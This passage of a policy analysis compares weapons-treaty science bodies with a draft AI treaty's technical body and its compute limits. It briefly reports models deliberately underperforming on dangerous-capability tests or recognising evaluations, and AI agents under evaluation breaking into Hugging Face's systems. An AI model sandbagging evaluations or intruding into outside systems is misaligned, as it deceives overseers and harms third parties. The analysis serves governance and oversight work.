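Kelle points out that a chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to a family, but many of the officials who apply the convention are not chemists and prefer a list of names. Software could do the checking, but states would first have to agree on which tools to trust. He also doubts that longer schedules can be enough, since "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He wanted states to use their 2023 review to reaffirm that the general purpose criterion covers assassinations as well as wars.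 Costanzi and Koblentz also value the criterion, but they want the missing families listed, including more of the carbamates. The two positions are compatible because the criterion and the schedules serve different purposes.

A compute threshold works like a family entry because it covers every model above a certain size without naming any. Like the Navalny agent, a model could escape the definition, in this case by getting its ability from something the compute count leaves out, such as distillation. The MIRI draft lists approved techniques for inspected training runs, so a new technique is forbidden until someone approves it, whereas a new nerve agent stays outside the inspection rules until someone lists it.

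Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American poison dart frogs, in samples from his body. Lawless, in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*, writes that the five governments blamed Russia and reported it to the OPCW for breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention. Epibatidine is not on the Convention's schedules, which name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so the accusation rests on the general purpose criterion. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, describes the poison as likely made in a laboratory rather than taken directly from a frog.

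Russia rejected the accusation and disputed the OPCW's right to discuss it. According to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026), Russia argued that epibatidine and similar toxins fall under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing scientific board to examine the question.

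## The Biological Weapons Convention without a science review body

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans toxins as well as germs, so killing someone with epibatidine would also violate it. But the BWC has no inspectors and no standing group of scientists to examine the case. Its member states, which numbered 187 by July 2024 according to CBW Events, agreed in 2022 to work towards a scientific body but were still negotiating over it four years later.

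### How the convention reviews science

The BWC relies on the general purpose criterion rather than schedules. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this criterion covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Because the BWC has no list to change, it has no counterpart to the chemical treaty's Article XV and no deadline for deciding whether a discovery matters.

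Article XII of the convention requires its review conferences, which member states hold about every five years, to take new science and technology into account. They do so briefly, according to CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025), and many governments accept that this isn't enough. Much of the material the conferences consider comes from papers that individual governments choose to write.

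Between conferences, states have tried various kinds of meeting. From 2012 to 2015, science was a standing agenda item, but it shared ten meeting days a year with other subjects (paper for the BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2015). The plan for 2018 to 2020 gave science its own two-day expert meeting each year (paper for the BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2019). Any state could attend, and a different regional group chaired it each time.

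Even this much depended on cooperation among member states. The 2016 review conference failed to agree on a programme, so member states had to settle one at their 2017 annual meeting. The 2023 annual meeting couldn't adopt its rules of procedure and, as CBW Events reports, discussed nothing of substance.

### What this leaves undone

CRISPR, a tool for editing genes precisely, is a much-cited example. It was easy to notice, but its implications for rules against hostile use are hard to work out. CBW Events observes that opinions about it have shifted even in the fairly short time that people have used it widely. A short discussion every five years covers the debate only as it stands at that moment, and nobody has the job of following up.

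In August 2026, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the talks on strengthening the BWC, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Making such a virus as a weapon is already illegal, but the BWC makes no one responsible for answering the other questions governments need answered: how much skill and equipment the work takes, whether companies that make DNA to order would spot a dangerous sequence unlike any on file, and whether their own laws cover the people doing the work.

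Other organisations do some of this work, though governments can choose whether to use it. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a RAND project that grades the risk of AI tools for biology and an open-source system from the biosecurity group IBBIS for screening DNA orders.

### Whether a purpose-based ban needs updating

One could argue that a ban that names no technology can't become outdated, and the BWC's record gives this some support. Many analysts think the treaty has covered the life sciences for five decades because its definitions don't mention particular technologies, according to CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025). Many commentators also feared that biological weapons would become widespread. They didn't, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit. Delegates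 drafting new measures in 2025 asked for the new text to be "technology-agnostic" too.

This is right about the definition, but somebody has to apply it, which takes current knowledge. Whether a stock of some microbe is too large for peaceful research depends on what a laboratory can now do with a small one. Export controls have to name the specific items they cover. States also exchange declarations about their biological activities, and because the forms for these can go out of date, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that states review the forms once in every five-year cycle.

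The purpose rule leaves the work of updating to 187 governments, which do it separately or not at all. Some have plenty of scientists to ask, while others send a single diplomat to the meetings in Geneva.

Still, the lack of a science body has probably harmed the BWC less than it would harm an AI treaty, because the BWC's ban doesn't depend on a numerical threshold.

### The 2022 decision and the breakdown of December 2024

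The 2022 review conference had detailed proposals for a science body. In the final week, drafters kept removing details in the hope of reaching consensus. In the sentence that remained, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" to review science and advise member states, with no object for the verb "develop".

The conference left the details to a Working Group open to every member state, with 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The group had to work by consensus, and its mandate also covered six other subjects, including verification, as well as a second mechanism, to promote international cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) reports that talks on the science body began in August 2023 with a paper from North Macedonia that many delegations accepted as a starting point.

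By December 2024 Meyer was proposing that a special conference set up both mechanisms in 2025, before the group had finished its other work. On the evening of 12 December, Russia halted the closed-door consultations. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) describes a dispute over paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, under which the group adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work" and passes it to the member states. If that paragraph also governed the two mechanisms, neither could start until the group had dealt with all its subjects.

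The next morning, Meyer told delegates that if they took this path, the mechanisms would at best "be born old". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading. The text doesn't clearly settle the matter. The sentence on the science body calls only for "appropriate recommendations" from the group and sets no timetable. Paragraph 16, which explains how the group's report reaches member states, allows for a special conference before the next review. Some of the detail drafters cut in 2022 might have prevented the argument.

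The majority might have been able to get past Russia's objection by calling a special conference. Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that one would meet if a majority of member states asked for it, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), and France had a declaration ready for them to sign. The rules of procedure also allow votes, but a vote would have been unprecedented in the BWC, and most states are wary of voting because they might be in the minority next time. The session ended without even a procedural report, and the group resumed its work the following August. The official account by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, mentions an objection from "one State party" but doesn't name it.

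### The design under negotiation

Governments first disagreed over whether to create a small board of selected experts, like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, or a forum open to experts from every state. The current design includes both. A Review Group open to all member states would discuss topics assigned by a review conference, and a smaller Reporting Committee would do most of the scientific assessment. Delegates had long agreed that the committee's experts would serve as individuals, and in February 2026 they agreed that it would have up to 25 members, the same number as the OPCW's board.

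The draft that delegates discussed in August gave the Review Group four days a year and the committee two meetings of three days each, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The committee could also meet online as often as it needed. On paper, that is more meeting time than the OPCW's regular budget funds for its board.

Temporary working groups would study particular topics. They would normally need 60 days' notice before meeting, but their members could agree to meet sooner. Delegates dropped an earlier idea for "emergency" meetings because it would have started an argument about what counts as an emergency.

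Assessed contributions, the shares that member states owe, would pay for the committee's experts. The working groups could use both assessed and voluntary contributions. A government that wanted a topic studied quickly might therefore offer to pay for it, which is useful but could give rich countries more say over which topics are studied.

### Who may start a study, and whether scientists must agree

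In February some states wanted only a review conference to be able to create a working group. Others wanted the annual meeting to be able to as well, since a question that arises just after a review conference would otherwise wait almost five years. Under a third option, the mechanism's chair would propose a group in writing and it would go ahead unless a state objected, which is quick but still gives every state a veto. In August, after Meyer had set aside the larger dispute about what the annual meeting may decide, delegates agreed on a paragraph under which groups "may be established for a specific time".

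He also set aside the question of consensus. Some governments had called for the scientists to issue only consensus reports, though many of them would accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. The word causes confusion because it can mean broad agreement among academics, while in diplomacy it means that nobody is actively objecting. At a UNIDIR event held alongside the August session, speakers with experience of scientific advice said that openly recording dissent is often more useful than forcing agreement.

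Consensus can work for scientific advice, and the OPCW's board reached it on riot control agents. It is riskier where governments treat the experts as their representatives, because one expert under instructions could then block a finding. The clauses on appointing and replacing members therefore matter. One option considered in February would have let a state replace its own expert mid-term, and many delegations disliked it because it made the experts look like government delegates.

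Requiring consensus may matter most when states decide whether the science review body survives. A paragraph in the August text would have each review conference decide whether to renew the body's mandate. Delegates provisionally agreed to everything in that paragraph except the words "by consensus". If those words stay in, a single state could end the body at any review conference, held every five years.

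### What the hesitant states want

CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Both say they want a science mechanism, but one that stays close to governments.

Russia argued that the committee should send its advice to the review conferences, not to an annual meeting with powers the treaty never gave it. Its delegate said in August that Article XII assigns the review of science to those conferences and that "Article 12 has not changed". Russia also opposed requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest. It said that it has no such national practice, that the government appointing an expert should be responsible for checking for conflicts, and that others could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work.

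Iran wanted the committee to report to the Review Group, where every government has a seat, and the Review Group to send its own advice to the review conference. Cuba agreed that the annual meeting shouldn't receive the reports. India acted more as a mediator. It suggested making the conflict-of-interest statements voluntary. Given experience under other treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, it thought the issue could become political.

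Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Panama, Singapore and others also wanted yearly reports. The next day, away from the main hall, a small group chaired by Pakistan reached a compromise. States would get a report every year through the Review Group, and the review conference would get a five-year compilation. This was a gain for the states that wanted faster advice.

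The United States didn't consistently side with either group. It pushed for annual reports, but was the only country to refuse language on gender balance and fair geographical representation among the experts. It also objected to letting donors other than member states, such as the European Union, pay into the fund for the cooperation mechanism.

### The package

Several of Russia's refusals in August were unrelated to science. Its delegate said Russia would approve paragraphs on the mechanism's leadership and its list of replacement experts once others approved paragraph 16 of a different annex. In the February draft, that paragraph covered measures a future verification group might consider. States disagree over whether such measures must be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about those words the day before.

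The science body is also tied to the cooperation mechanism, and according to CBW Events, neither is likely to pass without the other. Many developing countries want easier access to equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, which Article X of the BWC promises. They see export controls and sanctions as breaking that promise, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help someone build a weapon.

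The transcript of 20 August (United Nations, 2026) illustrates this. Cuba and Belarus wanted the text to mention "obstacles" to cooperation, while Australia preferred "challenges". China and Iran wanted national rules on transfers to be consistent with Article X in particular. The United States proposed a sentence on the importance of controlling transfers to stop proliferation. India, which was trying to broker a compromise, said delegations couldn't be seen to give way on one issue before they knew what they would get on the others.

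Each of these positions is understandable, but together they make the science text a bargaining chip. Meyer reminded delegates that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The October 2025 draft includes a modest fallback, in which the convention's small support unit would collect experts' views using its existing resources, but even that is part of the same package.

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events. The share was about 75% after the February session and 93.5% after August, counting text that delegates had approved only informally. These figures overstate the progress because delegates settled the easy paragraphs first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports measurable progress on the science mechanism in the August session but says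 transfer controls remained deeply contested. Bencini was optimistic that delegates would reach a deal in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

The tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to run until 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session by video that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

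### Creating the body in the original treaty

Even with agreement in December, the 2027 review conference would have to adopt the science body, five years after the decision to develop one. Meyer warned in August that if the conference merely began another process, parts of the package might have to wait until the next review conference, in 2032.

States have spent four years negotiating over who may put questions to a scientific body and who may read its answers, although the body couldn't change anything by itself. The speakers at UNIDIR's event agreed that it should be strictly advisory, like the OPCW's board. The International Science Council (2025) had likewise called for a dedicated body to give continuous advice.

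Delay also leaves fewer negotiators with the relevant knowledge. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimates that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of government representatives had this training, because the other diplomats who received it had moved to new posts.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided much of this by providing for a scientific board in the treaty itself. Governments still argued about the board's terms of reference, but not about whether it should exist. An AI agreement could do the same, and could also fix the reporting schedule and give the body a permanent mandate. During negotiations, a state that disliked the body would have to weigh its objection against everything else it wanted from the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, that state can withhold consent to a new body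 and still keep all its other benefits.

The BWC may be an unusually hard case because it has 187 members and a strong habit of avoiding votes. A smaller coalition might be able to add a technical body later. Some BWC delegates are already talking privately about taking the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no counterpart to the BWC's Article X, so a science body there wouldn't need a matching deal on cooperation.

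## What a technical body for AI would measure, and how it would find out

Writing a technical body into the original treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators did, ensures that the body will exist, but it also needs evidence. The OPCW's board relies mostly on what other people publish, and in 2011 it had almost nothing it could verify about the Novichok agents. The MIRI draft's Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would have much better evidence, because developers would have to show it the code, the data and, on request, the finished model from every training run above 10^22 FLOP. With that access it could probably track slow gains in efficiency fairly well, but it would have much more trouble with methods that developers keep out of declared runs.

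### Evidence for moving a limit

The most useful single measurement is the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If that figure falls, the compute limit permits more than governments intended, and they can use the size of the fall to work out how far to lower the limit.

Tests of models trained just under the limit show whether anything the treaty permits has become dangerous. If the best of these models began to do well at automating AI research, governments would have a reason to lower the limit even if efficiency had barely changed, because the original number was a guess. The CTB may authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology, and years of harmless results from those runs would support a higher limit.

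The CTB would also need to know how much extra inference improves a model's performance. It could run each model with the usual amount of reasoning, then with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much, and record where the scores level off. If drafters set the training limit assuming that scores stop improving beyond a hundredfold increase, but scores are still rising at a thousandfold, the limit is too high. Scher and colleagues point out that a newly discovered way of prompting could make an old model much better at some critical task, so the CTB would need to check prompting too.

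Signs of new methods are weaker evidence, but they may come earlier. A developer who wants to use a new technique in a monitored run has to get it onto the CTB's approved list, so the CTB learns that the technique exists. Another sign is a training loss that falls faster than expected for the compute used. The CTB can use these signs to decide what to test, but not to calculate a new limit.

### How Article XIII would work

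Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the CTB require tests of any model that came out of a declared run, including an older model that a developer has trained further. The CTB chooses the tests and can change them, and its officials carry them out at its own facilities or at a monitored chip cluster. Currently, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts.

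Officials from member states may learn which tests the CTB ran and receive a summary of the results. They don't get access to another country's model unless the model's owner agrees.

The results inform the training limits, the size of chip cluster that may stay outside monitored sites, the methods for checking how chips are used, and the boundaries of restricted research. One finding could affect several of these rules. If 3 × 10^21 FLOP became enough to train what once took 10^22, the monitoring threshold would be too high, and the 16-chip allowance might be as well. The CTB's Director-General would then propose changes under Article III.

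Parts of the article need tightening. The CTB "may" require tests, but the article sets no schedule, and measuring yearly change requires comparable tests every year. The article also covers only models from declared runs. The most capable models in use would be ones that companies trained before the treaty, and the CTB would have no clear right to test them unless somebody trained them further. It could download the ones with published parameters but would need the owner's cooperation for the rest.

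If declared runs may use only techniques on the approved list, their results show only how efficient those techniques are. A laboratory that had secretly found a way to cut compute tenfold wouldn't use it in front of inspectors. The CTB could then correctly report that declared models had hardly improved, even though the danger from a 10^24 FLOP run had grown tenfold. Scher and colleagues seem aware of this limitation, since they say monitoring would keep the CTB only "(somewhat) up to date" with progress that happens despite the bans.

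### Two measurements a year apart

In this invented example, the CTB gives every declared model a science test and a mathematics test. For each test, it finds the smallest training run that produced a model with a chosen score, and it repeats the process a year later.

| Test and score | Compute needed, year 1 | Compute needed, year 2 | Yearly gain | Limit that holds this ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
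| Science, 60% | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.5 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Mathematics, 40% | 8 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 8 | 1.25 × 10^23 |

The yearly gain g is the first year's compute divided by the second year's. For measurements t years apart, g = (C1/C2)^(1/t).

The science and mathematics tests give very different results for the same models, and both results are correct. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in real models. A state that wants a loose limit will prefer the science test. Averaging the two results would be a mistake if mathematics is closer to what makes superintelligence possible. The parties would do better to agree on the tests, and on how to combine them, before anyone sees the results.

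Measurement error matters just as much. Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 20 points to the science score. A 3-point error in the score then shifts the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.4. If the errors in the two years go in opposite directions, the ratio is off by a factor of 2, and the true gain could be from 1.25 to 5. The right limit would then lie between 8 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

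Measuring over three years would narrow the range to about 2.0 to 3.1, because the same errors would be spread over a longer period. But if efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then match a run that used almost 16 times as much compute at the start. Longer tests and more models would be better than waiting, and perhaps the CTB should also train its own small reference models every year.

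*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes an example of how badly two data points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million in a year, which is absurd. The gap probably reflects differences in how the two companies used their compute more than a month of progress. A CTB estimate should therefore compare the most efficient models of each year, not just any two available models.

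Past trends won't help much either, because Gundlach and colleagues tie them largely to growing compute budgets, which a treaty would freeze. The CTB would have to take new measurements of the gain, preferably at several fixed amounts of compute, such as 10^22, 10^23 and just under 10^24 FLOP.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can't separate a very capable model from a better one when both score near the top. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the best models now get about 95%, up from 36% in 2023. A training cap should keep tests useful for longer, but the CTB would still need harder ones in reserve.

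Models can score too high because the answers were in their training data, which makes the efficiency gain look larger than it is. The usual defence is to keep the questions private. Models can also score too low on purpose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that some models may recognise a test, and that a model could hold back in a test of dangerous abilities, by its own choice or because a person told it to. Under a treaty, developers would have a motive to give that instruction, since an unexpectedly good score from a small run could lower the limit for everyone. The CTB would at least have the model itself, so it could examine the model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Outside evaluators can use this technique on closed models only if companies give them deeper access.

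### Finding out what developers do not publish

Published estimates of efficiency depend on openness that a ban would reduce. Ho and colleagues, for instance, used test results that developers had made public. The leading companies already keep their best methods secret, and private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel. Under the MIRI draft, publishing or teaching prohibited research would be a violation, so the open literature would shrink most in the areas the CTB most needs to follow.

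Inspection is the best source of information on large training runs. Inspectors can compare the declared code with what the chips are doing, and the CTB can rerun a declared workload to check the declaration. The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites elsewhere, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, its first members, could each block an inspection of themselves.

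Research on better methods doesn't need a large site. Patel and Han measured big savings from better training text in runs of 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the reporting threshold. An inspector at a data centre would never see work like that.

Compulsory reporting would reveal some of this research. States would have to give the CTB's Research Controls division access to "controlled" research, the category that is restricted but still legal. They would also have to set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally discover a forbidden method, and share those reports with the division. Dishonest laboratories wouldn't use the channel, but their failure to report would itself be a violation, much as failing to declare a Novichok site became one after 2020.

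Interviews can uncover ideas that nobody has yet tried at scale, and the number of researchers is manageable. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the technical reports and announcements of six developers, and they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The researcher's own government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this makes interviews a poor way to learn about that government's secret projects.

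The CTB would need whistleblowers for that. The draft would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent them from reporting, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues leave open whether to pay them, because it might look like paying citizens to betray their country. A whistleblower can't supply a reliable value for g, but an engineer could report that her laboratory matched last year's best permitted model with a tenth of the compute. That would give the CTB a reason to ask for an inspection and something specific to look for.

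Reports and inspections are therefore suited to detecting slow drift in declared runs, while interviews and whistleblowers are more likely to reveal a jump. The CTB would also depend on national intelligence services. The draft requires it to share everything it has with the United States and China, but whether they share intelligence in return would depend largely on their goodwill. Governments that knew about Novichoks kept quiet to protect their sources. A government that learned of a rival's new training method might keep quiet for the same reason, or because it wanted to use the method itself.

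### Whether explaining a change would spread the method

Suppose the CTB finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training sevenfold, so the limit has to fall. States and companies will want to know why, but a full explanation would reveal the method to anyone willing to break the treaty, including unmonitored people with fewer than 16 chips.

The CTB could publish the test scores, the estimated gain and the new limit, and leave out the method. This is probably the right default, but every competent researcher could still infer from a sudden sevenfold cut that a large gain exists, and people search harder for something they know is there. If the limit already changed every year, the CTB could include a small discovery in the regular revision, where nobody could distinguish it from the usual change, but a large one would still stand out.

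The approved list keeps a new method out of monitored runs without the CTB having to name it. The rules on restricted research do have to describe what they cover, because researchers can't avoid a topic unless somebody tells them what it is. A broad description, such as "methods that greatly reduce training compute", reveals little but leaves honest researchers unsure whether their work is legal.

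The draft is inconsistent about who may see the findings. Article XIII guarantees states only a summary of test results, and the Director-General may release details to states or the public only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But under Article X, the CTB "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". If that provision prevails, a method that inspectors find in a French or Japanese laboratory goes straight to the two governments best placed to exploit it in secret. A final text should at least exempt the technical details of new methods from Article X, or let only a few named officials see them.

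If the evidence for a lower limit is kept secret, a country that has to accept the limit may suspect that its rivals want to hold back its industry. To reduce that suspicion, a few scientists from different countries, all with security clearance, could check the evidence and say publicly whether they agree with the conclusion. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since it has to protect industrial secrets but still publishes detailed reports on nuclear developments.

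### Who would do the work

Most of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies that a limit would hurt. Excluding them would leave the CTB unable to judge a new method, but an adviser with shares in an AI company would make money if the limit went up. The draft's Article III, which sets up the CTB, has no rule on conflicts of interest. It would need one covering shareholdings and future job offers as well as current employers.

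A ban would make recruitment easier in one respect, because many researchers would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Employing former AI developers as evaluators would serve the same purpose and give the CTB their expertise.

Governments will also want seats. Under the draft, every member state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which decides what counts as restricted research. If nearly every country joined, well over a hundred government delegates would be deciding a technical question. It would be safer to let them comment on the classifications and leave the testing to permanent staff.

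The UN panel is a useful trial of stricter rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. They come from companies, governments and universities, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office.

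These rules didn't prevent arguments about independence. A US official quoted in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer called the selection of the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates "nontransparent" and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine was worried about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Disclosure rules for members don't cover who funds the body. The MIRI draft avoids private donors by charging the Executive Council's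 members for the CTB's regular budget, but this makes the CTB dependent on the two governments it most needs to check.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments might want to give the job to one of the two international scientific assessments of AI that already exist. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other is the work of a UN panel that first met in March 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published its preliminary report in July.

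| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain | Assess existing research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Members | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints for three years | Independent writers, with an advisory panel that governments and international organisations nominate |
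| Access | Published research and what others choose to share | Published research, with comments from reviewers who include AI companies |
| Output | A yearly report, plus briefs on particular topics | A periodic report, with shorter updates in between |
| Can it recommend a threshold? | No | No |
| Can it demand confidential data? | No | No |

The UN General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a 10^24 FLOP run now achieves what once took 10^25, but it couldn't recommend that governments lower the limit. The International AI Safety Report likewise leaves policy choices to governments. Findings from both could help a treaty if someone else had the job of acting on them.

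Lack of access is the bigger obstacle. The panel says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this, and the two share a chair and draw on the same literature, so they don't confirm the point independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed that report, but commenting on a draft doesn't require a company to reveal how it trains its models.

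The panel's exclusion of military AI would leave a serious gap in a ban, because the panel couldn't study a secret military training programme, one of the violations governments would fear most.

The panel has been fast, though. It produced the July report within about three months of its first meeting, after one three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. The OPCW's working group on AI, by comparison, took 22 months from recommendation to report. The panel's report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point, so one dissenter can't hold it up. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In September the panel followed the report with a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at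 OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The brief also shows how much the choice of question matters. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model, and they criticise the panel's "structural opacity". The first charge is a little unfair, because the panel did identify neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But a body that picks its own cases should explain its choices, and so should a CTB that picks its own tests.

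The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Treaty parties could ask it to estimate efficiency each year from open sources, so that countries outside the Executive Council could compare its estimate with the CTB's confidential figure. If the two differed widely, the cause might be a method that only the CTB had seen, and those countries would have good reason to ask about it.

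## What draft AI treaties and AI laws say about changing their thresholds

The Coalition Technical Body's (CTB's) measurements don't change a limit until someone with the legal power to change it acts. Under the MIRI draft, the CTB's Director-General can lower a limit the same day, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. The European Union and California already have compute thresholds in law, but their procedures for changing them are slower, and neither lets its experts set the number.

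### Who can change what under the MIRI draft

Article III of the draft puts the CTB under an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could add other members. The Council needs consensus to do anything new, and each member can veto a CTB decision. It appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person early. A recall presumably needs consensus too, so neither government could dismiss a Director-General on its own for proposing an unwelcome limit, but either could refuse a second term.

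| Change | How it starts | What the Executive Council does |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research | The Director-General makes it at once | Has to approve it, or it lapses after thirty days |
| Ordinary change to technical definitions and inspection methods | The CTB proposes it | Any member can veto it |
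| Change to the list of approved training techniques | The CTB proposes it | Any member can veto it |
| Fundamental change to the treaty | A formal amendment | Has to agree by consensus |

Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because they think the agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to consent. Every other member state must therefore follow limits it had no vote on, though the Council can invite selected states to its debates and show them sensitive information. A state that still objects can withdraw with twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's summary of the draft. During that time the CTB and the Council may act to ensure the country doesn't keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

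Article XIV adds a review conference every three years. At a threefold yearly gain, a 27-fold drift could build up between conferences, so they can't be the main way to update the numbers. They are better suited to slower questions, such as whether training compute is still the right measure. Scher and colleagues also suspect that the numbers may not belong in the treaty's main text. They point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, which left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

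The draft is unclear about what happens when a government fails to respond to an ordinary proposal. Under Article III, the CTB proposes changes and the Council can veto its recommendations, which suggests that a proposal takes effect unless somebody objects. But the same article requires consensus for the Council's own decisions, and a lawyer could argue that adopting a new limit is such a decision.

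Oddly, under the first reading, an ordinary cut would stand if a government did not respond, but an urgent one would lapse, since urgent changes explicitly need approval after thirty days. A careful Director-General could avoid this by filing an ordinary proposal for the same threshold on the day of the emergency cut, but a single rule for both would be better.

The paragraph on ordinary proposals also has a small cross-referencing error. It lists the articles it covers but omits Article VIII, on restricted research, even though Article VIII refers to that procedure for changing its own boundaries. A state that wanted to keep some line of research legal could exploit the omission.

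### An emergency cut that one member blocks

Suppose an engineer tells the CTB that her laboratory has found a method that cuts training compute sevenfold, about as much as the transformer did. The Director-General, who may act alone if inaction "poses a security risk", decides that it does and divides the main limits by seven. Thirty days later, one of the two governments refuses to approve the change.

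| Limit | Before | During the emergency | After one member blocks it | What the old limit is worth with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^21 | 10^22 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Unmonitored cluster | 16 H100s | 2 | 16 | 112 H100s |

The old numbers return, and everyone now knows that the CTB considers them too high.

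The veto is a smaller obstacle for the training limit than it seems, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run above the monitoring threshold. If China blocked the lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse every run above 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, including those in China. Either government can therefore tighten the training limit in practice, but loosening it requires both. The CTB can also pause a worrying run or a whole class of runs, with no thirty-day limit, though a Council member could presumably veto such a pause.

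None of this helps below the monitoring threshold, where there are no inspectors. With the new method, sixteen H100s could match the old 10^24 FLOP model in about 104 days instead of two years. The run would still be illegal, because it would use 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP without being reported, but nobody would have to declare the chips.

So the emergency power matters most for the monitoring threshold and the cluster size, and thirty days is far too short for a change to the cluster size. The draft gives states 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their larger clusters and move them to declared sites, but it has no timetable for moving smaller clusters if the size threshold is later lowered. If owners got the same 120 days, an emergency cut would lapse three months before anyone had to comply.

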